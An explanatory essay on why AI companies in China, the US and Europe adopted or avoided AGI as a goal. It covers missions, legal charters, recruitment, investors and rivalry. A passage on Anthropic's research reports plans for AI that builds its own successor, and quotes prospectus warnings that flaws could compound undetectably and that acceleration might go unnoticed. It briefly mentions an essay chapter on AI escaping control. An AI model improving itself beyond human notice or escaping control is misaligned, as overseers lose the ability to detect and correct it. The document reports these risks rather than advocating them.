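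At Alibaba's annual cloud conference in September, Wu described AGI as the starting point for artificial superintelligence, no longer as the end goal (Zhang, 2025, *Alibaba Ramps Up AI Investment, Sees AGI as Starting Point*). According to Geopolitechs' summary in *Alibaba CEO*, he expected AGI to free people from 80% of routine work and superintelligence to produce "super scientists" and "super engineers". TechNode's *Alibaba pitches Qwen as Android of the AI era* (2025) reports that he saw development moving from general intelligence to systems that act on their own, and then to systems that improve themselves. At a conference in Wuzhen in November, he described AGI as a present reality (Zhang, 2025, *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud*).

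Within nine months, Alibaba named AGI as its main goal, set a further goal beyond it and declared that AGI had arrived. An open-ended goal suits a company that sells computing power. Alibaba is spending real money on infrastructure, but it also rents much of that infrastructure to customers. Its corporate mission is still to make it easy to do business anywhere.

Moonshot, the start-up behind the Kimi models, describes its mission as finding the best way to turn energy into intelligence. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, has spoken more directly about AGI in interviews. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, mostly does other things and, like Amazon, leaves the goal of AGI to one part of the company. Its research group, Seed, says it is looking for new approaches to 通用智能, "general intelligence", and in January 2025 it added a programme called Seed Edge for long-term AGI research.

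Unlike OpenAI, none of the six companies has a charity or a public agreement behind its goal. DeepSeek's commitment depends on Liang, who holds 99% of the votes at High-Flyer.

### Where the goal came from

The goal came largely from abroad. High-Flyer's phrase "benefits all of humanity" is OpenAI's. Liang told Yu that the decisive events for people in the field had been AlexNet, the image-recognition program that revived neural networks in 2012, and OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. He planned to replicate GPT-4 while studying it, and he started hiring at the end of 2022, when ChatGPT had just become popular. He cited OpenAI's early backers as people who had invested without thinking about returns.

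His interest in AI predated ChatGPT, though. As a student at Zhejiang University in 2008, he was already convinced that AI would change the world, and by 2021 High-Flyer had about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, far more than it needed for trading. Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University's computer science department. An older company profile, also reproduced by Caproasia, gives its mission as "teaching machines to think like humans" and describes combining language models with knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts. Zhipu now dates this objective to its founding in 2019, before ChatGPT but a year after OpenAI's Charter. It made that claim in 2026, when an early start was good for its reputation.

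Liang added a Chinese reason for pursuing the goal. He thought China had spent thirty years making money from other people's inventions, and that the real gap with the United States was "the difference between originality and imitation". AGI was hard enough to attract researchers who wanted to close that gap. The neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo was less troubled by imitation in an interview translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. He said that R1 was not an original breakthrough "from 0 to 1" but very fast development "from 1 to 100", and that such development may matter more.

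### State policy and the case for applications

Chinese policy is mostly consistent with Poo's view. Xinhua's *China launches project to promote use of AI in sci-tech research* (2023) lists uses such as drug development and crop breeding as the science ministry's priorities. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70% uptake of smart devices, agents and similar applications by 2027. The Communist Party's Politburo did call for attention to 通用人工智能 in April 2023, two weeks after High-Flyer's announcement, but the term could mean either machines equal to people or versatile models for industry. The National Natural Science Foundation of China's *关于发布可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2023年度项目指南的通告* uses a related word, 可通用, for methods that work across many problems. It calls for these methods to be explainable, less dependent on labelled data and applied by scientists, but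 does not call for human-level AI.

The ambiguity lets companies pursue AGI and follow policy under the same four or six characters. DeepSeek's free models also serve the state's purpose directly, since businesses and government bodies connected R1 to their own systems after its release. Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* reported that officials invited Liang to comment on government policy in January 2025. He told investors that the government "won't give me a single cent". *The DeepSeek Thesis* warns against taking this literally, given how much power the party has over a small laboratory, and notes that he buys Huawei's chips largely to support a domestic supply. The state and Liang both want Chinese technology that does not depend on America, and for now this shared aim matters more than whether they agree about AGI.

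The best-known Chinese sceptic of the goal is Zhu Xiaohu, an investor at GSR Ventures, who said in 2024 that he believed in applications that could make money at once and was happy to leave AGI to others. The case for his view is that a new generation of models arrives every few months, so a start-up that spends its money on research may own nothing of value a year later, while one with customers can switch to whichever model is best. Liang called Zhu logically consistent but better suited to companies that make money fast, and pointed out that America's most profitable firms had built up deep technology first.

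Zhu's argument is strong for a company that depends on venture capital, and Liang had conceded much of it in 2023, when he said that basic research gave a very poor return. DeepSeek could ignore the problem because a hedge fund financed it. After R1, Zhu said that DeepSeek had almost made him believe in AGI. In 2026, Liang assured his new investors that if technical progress stopped, DeepSeek could go "all-in on selling APIs", which means charging other companies to use its existing models.

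## Companies that avoid the term AGI

Zhu Xiaohu was happy to leave AGI to other people. Several prominent developers outside China also leave it out of their missions. Anthropic avoids the term but is trying to build something very close to AGI, which its chief executive calls "powerful AI". Yann LeCun, who now has his own company, objects to the concept itself. Apple has shown little interest in either the term or the technology, and mostly wants better features for its phones and computers.

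### Anthropic's mission and legal purpose

Seven people who had worked at OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. They included Jack Clark, the physicist Jared Kaplan, Daniela Amodei and her brother Dario, who had led research at OpenAI. The company's mission is to ensure "that the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI". Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI in 2016 as AI that causes a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.

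Transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world, whereas AGI is defined by what it can do. Narrow systems that ran laboratories, farms and power stations might transform the economy even if none could hold a conversation. An AI that could do every job would transform very little if governments prevented its use. Anthropic's mission, like OpenAI's, commits the company to an outcome for everyone rather than to building anything, so a rival's success could also fulfil it.

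Anthropic's legal purpose does include building AI. As a public benefit corporation and not a charity, Anthropic does not file the kind of tax returns in which Simon Willison traced OpenAI's mission. But Willison (2026) found copies of its certificates of incorporation, which Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from the state of Delaware. In 2021 the purpose was to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". In every later version up to 2024, the last part reads "for the long term benefit of humanity". Anthropic states this purpose in almost the same words on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public.

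Anthropic's legal purpose refers to "advanced AI", a term with no capability threshold, whereas OpenAI's depends on a particular kind of machine, AGI. Anthropic could fulfil its purpose by responsibly maintaining its current Claude models for the next fifty years, with no duty to build anything more capable. The word "responsibly" might give its directors a reason to stop.

The covers of the October prospectus and of *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, do not mention AGI, and the description of the purpose is identical in both. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic had added text on AI safety in an earlier amendment. Under the heading "Our mission" on its website, Anthropic (2026) is vaguer still, writing that AI will have a vast impact and that the company is dedicated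 to "securing its benefits and mitigating its risks". The company has "transformative AI" in its mission, "advanced AI" in its certificate and plain "AI" on its website, while its chief executive writes about "powerful AI", the only one of these terms that comes with a detailed definition.

Anthropic's directors have to weigh this purpose against the interests of shareholders and of the people the company's conduct affects. Delaware law lets shareholders sue over this duty if they together own 2% of a listed company, or $2 million of its shares if that is less. At $74 a share, the middle of the range in the November amendment, about 27,000 shares would have been enough. Winning would be much harder, because the law protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it. OpenAI's agreements with the two attorneys general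 are stricter on matters of safety and security.

Anthropic relies more on how its directors are chosen. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, generally elects a majority of the board. The seven founders hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. He also thought the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November with this structure in place, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic伪人公司* (2026).

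### Why the Amodeis dislike the word

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay about the good that AI could do, Dario Amodei called AGI "an imprecise term" that had gathered "sci-fi baggage and hype". Producta's *Comments on "Machines of Loving Grace" by Dario Amodei* reproduces the passage. Amodei preferred "powerful AI" or "Expert-Level Science and Engineering". He has also called AGI a marketing term.

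Amodei's other objection was to the kind of mission he had helped to pursue at OpenAI. He wrote that he was often turned off by the way AI company leaders talked about the world after AGI, as though it were their mission to bring it about single-handedly, "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He thought it was dangerous to see companies as shaping the world on their own, or to see practical technological goals "in essentially religious terms".

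Amodei applied the same standard to people who fear AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*, his 2026 essay on AI's risks. He complained that some of the least sensible voices had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, using language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction" and calling for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He expected this to cause a backlash, and thinks it did.

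The complaint about imprecision is fair, but Amodei's own style makes the one about science fiction harder to take seriously. He opens the 2026 essay with a scene from *Contact*, a film about aliens, and names the chapter on AI that escapes control after a line spoken by the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He sums up powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". *The AGI Mythology*, published by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, uses this image as an example, alongside the profit test for AGI that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed. A phrase with fewer associations probably makes discussion calmer, but readers who find the promise of AGI overblown will not be reassured by a comparison to fifty million Nobel Prize winners.

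Daniela Amodei has a different objection, which is that AI progress has made the term outdated. She told CNBC in January 2026 that AGI was "such a funny term", according to Tech Newsday's *The AGI concept is already outdated, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026). She said it had once been a useful way of asking when AI would be as capable as a person, and that by some definitions AI had already passed that point. Briefly's *Anthropic's president says the idea of AGI may already be outdated* quotes her conceding in the same interview that Claude still could not do many things that people can do. She concluded that the idea was perhaps not wrong, "but just outdated".

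Both of her observations are correct, and they are compatible. A model can write code as well as a professional engineer and still be unable to do many ordinary jobs. But a definition that covers the full range of intellectual work is still current if no model had met it. The outdated idea is that machines would reach human level at everything at about the same time. Her brother's term has the same problem, since a model could pass Nobel level in mathematics years before it did so in biology.

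### Powerful AI compared with the Charter's AGI

Amodei defined powerful AI in the 2024 essay and repeated the definition word for word in 2026. He expects powerful AI to be similar to today's language models, with six properties. The OpenAI Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which partly overlaps with Amodei's definition.

| Property | Powerful AI | The Charter's AGI |
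|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, mathematics, engineering and writing | Better than "humans" at most economically valuable work, without saying which humans |
| Means of working | Everything a person has when working remotely, including video, mouse, keyboard and internet access, used with more skill than the most capable people | No requirement |
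| Autonomy | Can go off and finish tasks that take hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification as a smart employee would | "Highly autonomous", with no length of task |
| Body | None, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer | No requirement, although physical jobs count as work |
| Number and speed | Millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed | No requirement |
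| Cooperation | Copies can work on separate tasks or together, perhaps with some specially trained for particular jobs | No requirement |

The two definitions differ most in the kind of work they require. Robots that were slightly better than the average worker at driving, cleaning, nursing and most office jobs, but very bad at original science, would be AGI under the Charter but fall far short of powerful AI. A model that outperformed every living scientist, lawyer and programmer would be powerful AI even if there were hardly any robots for it to control, but it might not count as AGI under the Charter.

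The other difference is that Amodei's definition includes the number of copies. A million copies working without sleep at ten times human speed would do as much thinking in a 168-hour week as about 42 million people working 40 hours each. Amodei's illustration is a country of 50 million geniuses who can take ten cognitive actions for every one that people take. Under the Charter, a single system that was very expensive to run might qualify as AGI, although it would hardly change the world. Powerful AI is by definition cheap enough to copy on a huge scale, which is why Amodei treats its arrival as a national security emergency.

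These calculations exaggerate how much the copies would achieve. Amodei notes that they may have to wait for physical processes, since greater intelligence doesn't make a cell culture grow faster. Copies of one model would also tend to share the same blind spots, so a million of them would be less useful than a million different scientists.

His definition is more specific than the Charter's, but not much easier to apply. There is no agreed test for whether a system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, especially in a field like writing, and "most relevant fields" is ambiguous in the same way as "most economically valuable work". An outsider could easily measure only the number of copies and their speed.

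A particular machine could therefore meet one definition and not the other. The difference matters less when the definitions are used as goals, because the methods for reaching them are largely the same and Amodei doesn't expect progress to stop at one and leave the other out of reach. He wrote in 2026 that if the trend of recent years continued, it could not be more than a few years before AI was "better than humans at essentially everything". Such an AI would meet the Charter's definition however one counted jobs. He also thought powerful AI might be only one or two years away, but could take considerably longer.

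### What Anthropic's research is for

Anthropic's research goal is more ambitious than its legal purpose. Amodei and his co-founders were among the first to document scaling laws, the finding that AI systems get predictably better at nearly every measurable cognitive skill as developers add computing power and training tasks. Amodei says Claude already writes much of the code at Anthropic, which speeds up the development of the next Claude. He thinks that within one or two years, a generation of AI might build its successor without people.

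In Mowshowitz's reading of the October prospectus, "closing the loop" in this way is Anthropic's core business plan, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. According to Huxiu, Tom Brown, another founder, also presented self-improvement to investors as a selling point. The plan is to go beyond human-level AI, and it resembles OpenAI's plan to build an automated researcher and Zuckerberg's expectation of self-improving systems.

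The prospectus contains warnings about the same loop. *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes a warning that a flaw in today's models could spread into the next versions and compound in ways that are hard to detect. Anthropic also admits that it may not notice a significant acceleration in its own development "until after it has occurred". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list a wide range of dangers in a prospectus, partly because shareholders have a harder time suing over risks they were told about, but few list human extinction. Mowshowitz still thought that Anthropic was playing down the danger to sound like a normal company.

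On 18 November, the day before the shares began trading, a group of critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They wrote that Anthropic and its rivals were racing to build superintelligence through self-improvement, and that Anthropic was using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public. The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the mathematician Peter Scholze and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI. The Center for AI Safety, which announced its support in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), also signed. The dispute is about whether Anthropic can be trusted to build such a system. Nobody involved seems to think that the company is aiming at something less than AGI because it uses another word.

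Anthropic had $17.0 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and had committed to buying $895.4 billion of computing power, according to Rijo. These figures don't show whether it is pursuing AGI, because much of the computing power will serve paying customers and would make sense for a company that only wanted to sell a very good coding assistant. A change in its safety policy is stronger evidence. Huxiu recounts that Anthropic promised in 2023 not to train or deploy catastrophic models and later removed the firm commitment. Kaplan argued that it would do no good for Anthropic to stop training. Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei and had defined transformative AI a decade before, acknowledged pushing for the change. The change is defensible if less careful rivals would carry on anyway, but Anthropic chose to continue its research rather than keep a promise that might have required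 it to stop.

### LeCun and Mistral: doubts about the concept

LeCun rejects the term AGI on principle because he thinks human intelligence is not general. He argued about this publicly with Demis Hassabis on X in December 2025, using the example of a visual task with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a picture contains a cat. If the eye sent the brain only three on-or-off signals, there would be 2³ = 8 possible pictures and 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for sorting them into yes and no. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, which allows 2 to the power of 2^1,000,000 rules. The brain, with roughly a hundred trillion connections, could learn only a vanishingly small share of them. LeCun thinks people seem general to themselves because they cannot imagine the problems they are unable to solve.

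Hassabis replied that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argued that no finite system can be good at everything, but a brain can in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. LeCun conceded that they were largely arguing about vocabulary, since he objected to using "general" to mean "human-level". He added that a person with an endless supply of pens and paper could compute anything, but would be hopelessly slow at most of it.

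LeCun's arithmetic is right, but it gives every possible problem equal weight, as the "no free lunch" theorem does. Almost all of the possible rules for sorting pictures sort them at random, and nobody would pay for a machine that had learned one of those, so the arithmetic has little bearing on what companies want to build.

In November 2025 Yann LeCun announced a company to continue his research on what he calls advanced machine intelligence, and it took the name AMI Labs. He wants to build systems that understand the physical world, remember, reason and plan complicated sequences of actions. Investors put in about $1 billion in March 2026. LeCun doubts that language models will ever be able to do these things, so he is working on a different design, the joint embedding predictive architecture. Given part of a video, a program of this kind converts it into a more abstract summary and predicts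 the summary of what comes next, rather than every pixel. This lets it leave out details such as the pattern of the leaves outside a window while still learning that a dropped cup will fall. Many people would call the result AGI if this worked, so LeCun's dispute with the other laboratories is mostly about the method and the timing.

Arthur Mensch, a former DeepMind researcher who runs the French developer Mistral, told the *New York Times* in 2024 that the rhetoric of AGI was "about creating God", and that as an atheist he did not believe in it. Amodei's complaint about prophets is similar, but he kept the goal and changed its name. Mensch's joke is a weak argument, because a person can find the talk of AGI embarrassingly religious and still seriously ask when machines will do most jobs better than people.

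Mistral promises in its slogan to put frontier AI "in your hands", and it has released the weights of many of its models. This goal concerns who controls AI and would make sense at any level of capability. Its engineers still train general-purpose language models and try to make each one better than the last. They do much the same research as laboratories that name AGI as their goal, with far less money, so Mistral's work is closer to OpenAI's than Mensch's remark suggests.

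### Cohere and Apple: different goals

Cohere, a Canadian company, sells language models to businesses and governments, many of which want to run them on their own computers to keep their data private. In job advertisements, it has said its mission is to "scale intelligence to serve humanity". The mission does not specify a capability that Cohere must reach, though it could pass for an AGI mission. Nick Frosst, a Cohere co-founder, told the *New York Times* in 2025 that the technology that companies were building was not sufficient to get to AGI, because it only predicted the next word or pixel. His forecast was about the methods of the time and left open whether AGI is possible.

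Frosst's scepticism is sincere, but it also suits a company with Cohere's customers. A bank that wants to search its own records doesn't need a machine that can do everything. Cohere can also get by on much less money than Anthropic. It raised $500 million in August 2025, while Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total at $141 billion. If Frosst is wrong about AGI, Cohere might lose its customers to a company with a much better model, but it would not have failed at anything it had promised.

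Apple is the clearest case of a company that wants something other than AGI. When it introduced Apple Intelligence in June 2024, it called it a "personal intelligence system" and showed it rewriting emails, summarising notifications and finding photographs. These features are useful only if they work reliably on an iPhone with a person's own messages and calendar, and Apple would gain little from a system that could also prove theorems. Apple employs AI researchers and trains its own models, but it treats AI as a part of its devices, like a camera or a screen.

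In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that the next generation of Apple's models would be based on Gemini. Sergey Brin had said that Google intended Gemini to be the first AGI. If Gemini does become AGI, Apple may sell it to a billion people without having tried to build AGI itself.

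## Why the goal spread among companies

Apple's lack of interest in AGI would have been normal for a large technology company in 2020. Over the next five years, Amazon, Meta, Alibaba and Microsoft all adopted AGI or superintelligence as a goal in some form. Progress in AI may have convinced them that AGI was possible. The goal may also have helped them hire scarce researchers or raise money, or they may simply have copied their rivals.

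### The order of events

Each date below is the earliest with good evidence that the company had the goal. The milestones are AlphaGo's victory at Go and OpenAI's releases of the language model GPT-3 and the chatbot ChatGPT.

| Date | Company and goal | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 to 2001 | Webmind: "real AI" | |
| 2010 | DeepMind and Vicarious: AGI | |
| 2015 | OpenAI: general AI in private, "digital intelligence" in public | |
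| March 2016 | | AlphaGo beats the Go champion Lee Sedol |
| Late 2017 | OpenAI: AGI in public | |
| 2019 | Zhipu: machines that think like humans (by its own later account) | |
| May 2020 | | GPT-3 |
| 2021 | Anthropic: "advanced AI" | |
| November 2022 | | ChatGPT |
| April 2023 | DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer: AGI | |
| July 2023 | xAI: understanding the universe, by way of AGI | |
| 2023 | Amazon: an AGI organisation | |
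| January 2024 | Meta: general intelligence | |
| 2024 | Moonshot: AGI | |
| June 2024 | Safe Superintelligence: superintelligence | |
| January 2025 | ByteDance: a programme of AGI research | |
| February 2025 | Alibaba: AGI | |
| November 2025 | Microsoft: "humanist superintelligence" | |
| December 2025 | MiniMax: AI for "the full range of human intellectual tasks" | |

Ten of the sixteen companies adopted the goal after ChatGPT's release. Four of those ten did not exist when it came out, so they could not have adopted the goal earlier. Amazon, Meta, ByteDance, Alibaba and Microsoft are a better test of ChatGPT's influence because all five were in business when AlphaGo won its match. None made AGI its own goal in the nearly seven years between that match and ChatGPT, although Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019. All five adopted the goal in the three years after ChatGPT's release.

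The order of events suggests that other companies adopted the goal more to copy a successful rival, OpenAI, than in response to technical progress. If technical progress alone had persuaded them, GPT-3 should have had more effect. ChatGPT used a later model of the same kind, which OpenAI had trained to hold a conversation. The bigger change was commercial. Millions of people started using ChatGPT, and Google and Meta suddenly looked slow.

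The dates are not conclusive, though. OpenAI released GPT-4, a much more capable model, less than four months after ChatGPT, so a company impressed by either would have acted at about the same time. Microsoft's date also depends partly on its contract with OpenAI, which restricted Microsoft's own AGI research until the autumn of 2025. DeepMind, at the other end of the table, adopted the goal before any of the milestones and had no successful rival to copy.

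### Counting AGI projects

The table leaves out dozens of small efforts. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) aimed to list every active AGI project in the world and identified 45. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72.

Fitzgerald and colleagues counted a project only if it called its work AGI or was trying to build something that people would consider AGI, human-level intelligence or superintelligence. The project also had to show some visible activity in the previous three years, such as a paper, a blog post or a change to its website. They excluded groups that worked only on deep learning, the method behind today's language models, unless those groups explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. There were already too many deep learning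 groups to examine one by one.

The rise from 45 to 72 projects came mostly from a better search. For the second survey, the researchers also searched Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Many of the projects they found there had already been running in 2017, so they corrected the earlier count to 70.

| | Active in 2017 (corrected) | Active in 2020 |
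|---|---|---|
| All projects | 70 | 72 |
| At private companies | 32 (46%) | 39 (54%) |
| At listed companies | 6 (9%) | 6 (8%) |
| At universities | 21 (30%) | 15 (21%) |

A few projects belonged to two kinds of institution, and the rest were at non-profits, in government or unaffiliated. Over the three years, 15 projects started and 13 stopped, so AlphaGo's victory evidently did not set off a rush of new AGI projects. Companies had, however, begun to replace universities as the usual place for this work. The survey relied on public information, mostly in English, so the totals are minimums. It also counted projects without regard to size, so a hobbyist and DeepMind each counted as one. Thirty of the 72 projects had about five full-time staff or fewer. The four largest were DeepMind, OpenAI and two academic brain-simulation projects in Switzerland.

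The list for 2020 also includes Microsoft Research AI, a Facebook project called CommAI, and laboratories at Baidu, Tencent and Uber. Some of Facebook's researchers were therefore working on AGI while Jerome Pesenti, the company's head of AI until 2022, was dismissing it as technobabble. After ChatGPT, AGI went from being a goal of some researchers at Meta and Microsoft to being a goal of the chief executive or the head of AI.

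### How technical progress changed minds

Technical progress had a clearer and earlier effect inside the laboratories. In emails that OpenAI (2024) published during its dispute with Musk, Ilya Sutskever's view of the problem changes within about seventeen months. In February 2016 he told Musk that nobody could build AI yet because the field lacked key ideas. He thought those ideas would come from top people and that large computing clusters mattered less.

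By July 2017 Sutskever had concluded that neural networks had been the right idea and had only needed modern hardware. A large cluster had once let a company run more experiments but not bigger ones, so a university could keep up. Now researchers could combine hundreds of processors in a single experiment 100 times larger than one machine could manage. Sutskever thought this had raised the minimum size of a competitive cluster by a factor of 10 to 100. He said several ideas were still missing, such as how a system could use what it knew about one thing to learn another, but he expected researchers to find them once they could run the relevant experiments in seven to ten days.

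He also expected hardware for deep learning to become ten times faster every year for four or five years, or 10,000 to 100,000 times faster overall. He wrote that in as little as four years, an overnight experiment with the right algorithm might offer "an actual chance of waking up to AGI". That was too optimistic, but these emails are good evidence that laboratory results made AGI look more achievable to the people trying to build it. They also help explain why the work moved from universities to companies, since few universities could buy 100 times as much hardware.

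Meta, a product company, came to want more general models as its work on AI progressed. Zuckerberg told The Verge in January 2024 that Meta had not expected many people to ask coding questions in WhatsApp, so teaching its Llama models to program had seemed unimportant. But learning to code turned out to help a model with logic and with organising knowledge. So even to build a good assistant, Meta had a reason to train it in skills that few users would ask for.

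### Recruitment and pay

In the same interview, Zuckerberg said it was important to tell people about the goal, since many leading researchers prefer ambitious problems. Kahn read the announcement as a message to researchers that Meta no longer dismissed AGI as technobabble and wanted to hire them. Recruiting explains why Zuckerberg announced the goal better than it explains why he chose it, since he could have pursued general intelligence quietly, but doing so would not have helped him recruit anyone.

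OpenAI's founders had relied on the same appeal. In draft openings for the 2015 announcement, both Musk and Altman admitted "the pay is low compared to what others will offer". They hoped the best people in the field would care more about the goal and the structure. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes these drafts and a February 2016 email in which Greg Brockman compared OpenAI's pay with its rivals'. Facebook had verbally offered one of the founding team, Wojciech Zaremba, about $1.25 million a year. OpenAI paid the founding team $275,000 each plus a stake in Altman's Y Combinator, worth about $260,000 a year at the exchange rate Brockman used for other recruits. Zaremba's pay and stake together were worth less than half of Facebook's verbal offer.

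However, the goal alone was not enough to recruit people. Another candidate, who was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook, was close to accepting but worried about the pay cut. Musk told Brockman to offer more, because without the best people "we will get whipped by Deepmind". According to Big Think, OpenAI offered Sutskever $1.9 million a year plus stock to leave Google.

Economists have measured what scientists will give up for work they value, although they have mostly studied the freedom to publish rather than an ambitious goal. The best scientists tend to get both more freedom and more money, so a simple comparison of salaries hides any sacrifice. Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, avoided this problem by comparing different job offers to the same person. He surveyed biologists who were looking for work in 1998 and 1999, and 66 of them had received more than one research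 offer, for a total of 166. Employers who let their scientists publish offered about 25% less on average, or $15,000 a year less on a typical salary of $60,000. But more than 90% of the offers allowed publishing, so the estimate depends on perhaps a dozen that did not.

Later work makes the sacrifice look smaller, or at least less common. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, used data on more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering. Over a third of those most likely to look for research jobs in industry would give up publishing without extra pay. Candidates from top institutions and those who rated their own ability highly wanted more pay to give up publishing, but they also cost more to hire even when they could publish. *How much does it cost to be a scientist?* (2016) found that the pay gap between universities and industry shrank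 from 28% to 13% after accounting for differences between the people who choose each.

Experiments in two online labour marketplaces came closer to testing the effect of a mission statement. Randomly chosen workers learned about the employer's social responsibility before naming their price for a short job. In one marketplace, the message had the most effect on the best performers, who gave up the extra pay they would otherwise have demanded. In the other, workers who saw it bid 44% less for the same job. Some may have been unhappy to accept less, though. The British Psychological Society describes research in which candidates were less likely to negotiate when an employer emphasised its social impact, perhaps because they felt asking for more would break an unwritten rule.

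A short online job differs greatly from a career in AI research, and nobody in these studies chose between a laboratory pursuing AGI and one that was not. OpenAI also offered researchers the freedom to publish, which makes the effect of its goal hard to isolate. The studies make it plausible that a mission can win over a strong candidate who has similar offers, but they give no reason to think it lets companies hire top researchers cheaply. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* reports that 68% of AI researchers in the United States worked in industry by 2019, up from 48% in 2001. Industry's pay advantage has also grown. The top 1% of scientists who publish from industry now earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, five times the gap in 2001.

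### Whether investors paid for AGI

Investors have backed companies that had the goal but no product. Peter Thiel backed DeepMind in 2010, and OpenAI's first donors could not expect any financial return. The clearest recent case is Safe Superintelligence, which raised $3 billion without a product or any plan to release one before achieving superintelligence.

Even there, it is hard to tell whether investors were paying for the goal or for Sutskever, who had already helped to build one enormously valuable company. Yann LeCun raised about $1 billion for AMI Labs while rejecting the whole concept of AGI, so a famous researcher with an ambitious plan can evidently raise that much without naming AGI as the goal. But LeCun did promise machines that could reason and plan, so his investors may have been paying for much the same thing under another name.

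Other investors wanted products. Liang Wenfeng found this was true of venture capitalists in China, so he funded DeepSeek through his hedge fund instead. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, it got rights only to technology that fell short of AGI.

OpenAI needed more capital because of its goal. The company says it realised in early 2017 that building AGI would require billions of dollars of computing power. It said this during a lawsuit over its conversion to a for-profit business, when the explanation was convenient, but emails from the time support it. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 graphics processors, while OpenAI had 600. Pitching AGI to Musk, a donor, he said that with enough money they had "a real chance at setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". Nine days later Brockman outlined a path from a non-profit to a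 for-profit company in 2018 and eventually to a government project, whose date he marked with question marks.

Money therefore better explains which companies could keep the goal than why they chose it. Webmind closed when an investor withdrew, and Adaptive AI set its AGI research aside to serve customers. Meta, Amazon, Alibaba and Microsoft already had plenty of money when they adopted the goal. They needed a reason for shareholders to accept much higher spending, and AGI may have given them one. Alibaba's Eddie Wu announced both the goal and a huge infrastructure budget on the same call with analysts.

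### Rivals and former colleagues

Companies took the goal from one another in two ways, the first of which was through people. Musk invested in DeepMind, then co-founded OpenAI to compete with it, and later started xAI to compete with OpenAI. Others left OpenAI to found Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. Mustafa Suleyman went from DeepMind to another start-up and then to Microsoft. Five companies in the table can therefore trace the goal to DeepMind through a founder, backer or senior executive. Fitzgerald and colleagues noticed the same pattern among smaller projects, many of which shared staff or a parent organisation.

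These people already believed in AGI and thought the wrong people were building it, so they were not simply copying DeepMind or OpenAI. Disagreements about control or safety spread the goal because each group that left a laboratory in protest started another with much the same aim.

Meta's adoption looks more like imitation. Kahn described it as an attempt to catch up with OpenAI, and pointed out that Zuckerberg's merger of two AI groups echoed Google's merger of DeepMind and Google Brain nine months earlier. High-Flyer also borrowed some of OpenAI's wording. But companies often copied the term without the plan, as Amazon did with its much less demanding definition of AGI.

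Rivalry, including between former colleagues, explains more of the cases in the table than recruitment or capital does. It also explains why recruitment and capital mattered when they did. Once DeepMind and OpenAI were offering researchers a chance to work on AGI, for example, a competitor without the goal was at a disadvantage in hiring. Technical progress was also necessary, since nobody would have copied OpenAI if its models had not worked. But Apple and Cohere could see the same progress and did not adopt the goal, probably because neither thought its business depended on having the most capable model.

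### Whether the mission is marketing

Dario Amodei has called AGI a marketing term, and some computer scientists are blunter. "AGI is just silly," Ben Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, told Fortune in an article about OpenAI. "I mean, it's not a thing." Recht objects to the concept. Even if he is right, that would not make Altman insincere, because people can devote their lives to looking for something that does not exist.

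A mission is probably only marketing if executives talk about it less in private than in public, the company's research does not follow it, and the company drops it whenever it costs money. The opposite pattern would suggest sincere belief, and the strongest evidence would be sacrifices made when no commercial reward was in sight.

By this standard, the early companies were mostly sincere. DeepMind's founders adopted AGI as their goal when most researchers thought it was eccentric, and later turned down a higher offer from Facebook. OpenAI's founders wrote more boldly about general AI in their private emails than in their announcement, the opposite of what one would expect if it were an advertising slogan. Those emails are not fully candid, because many were addressed to Musk, who was funding OpenAI. But the founders also planned their hiring and hardware around AGI five years before ChatGPT.

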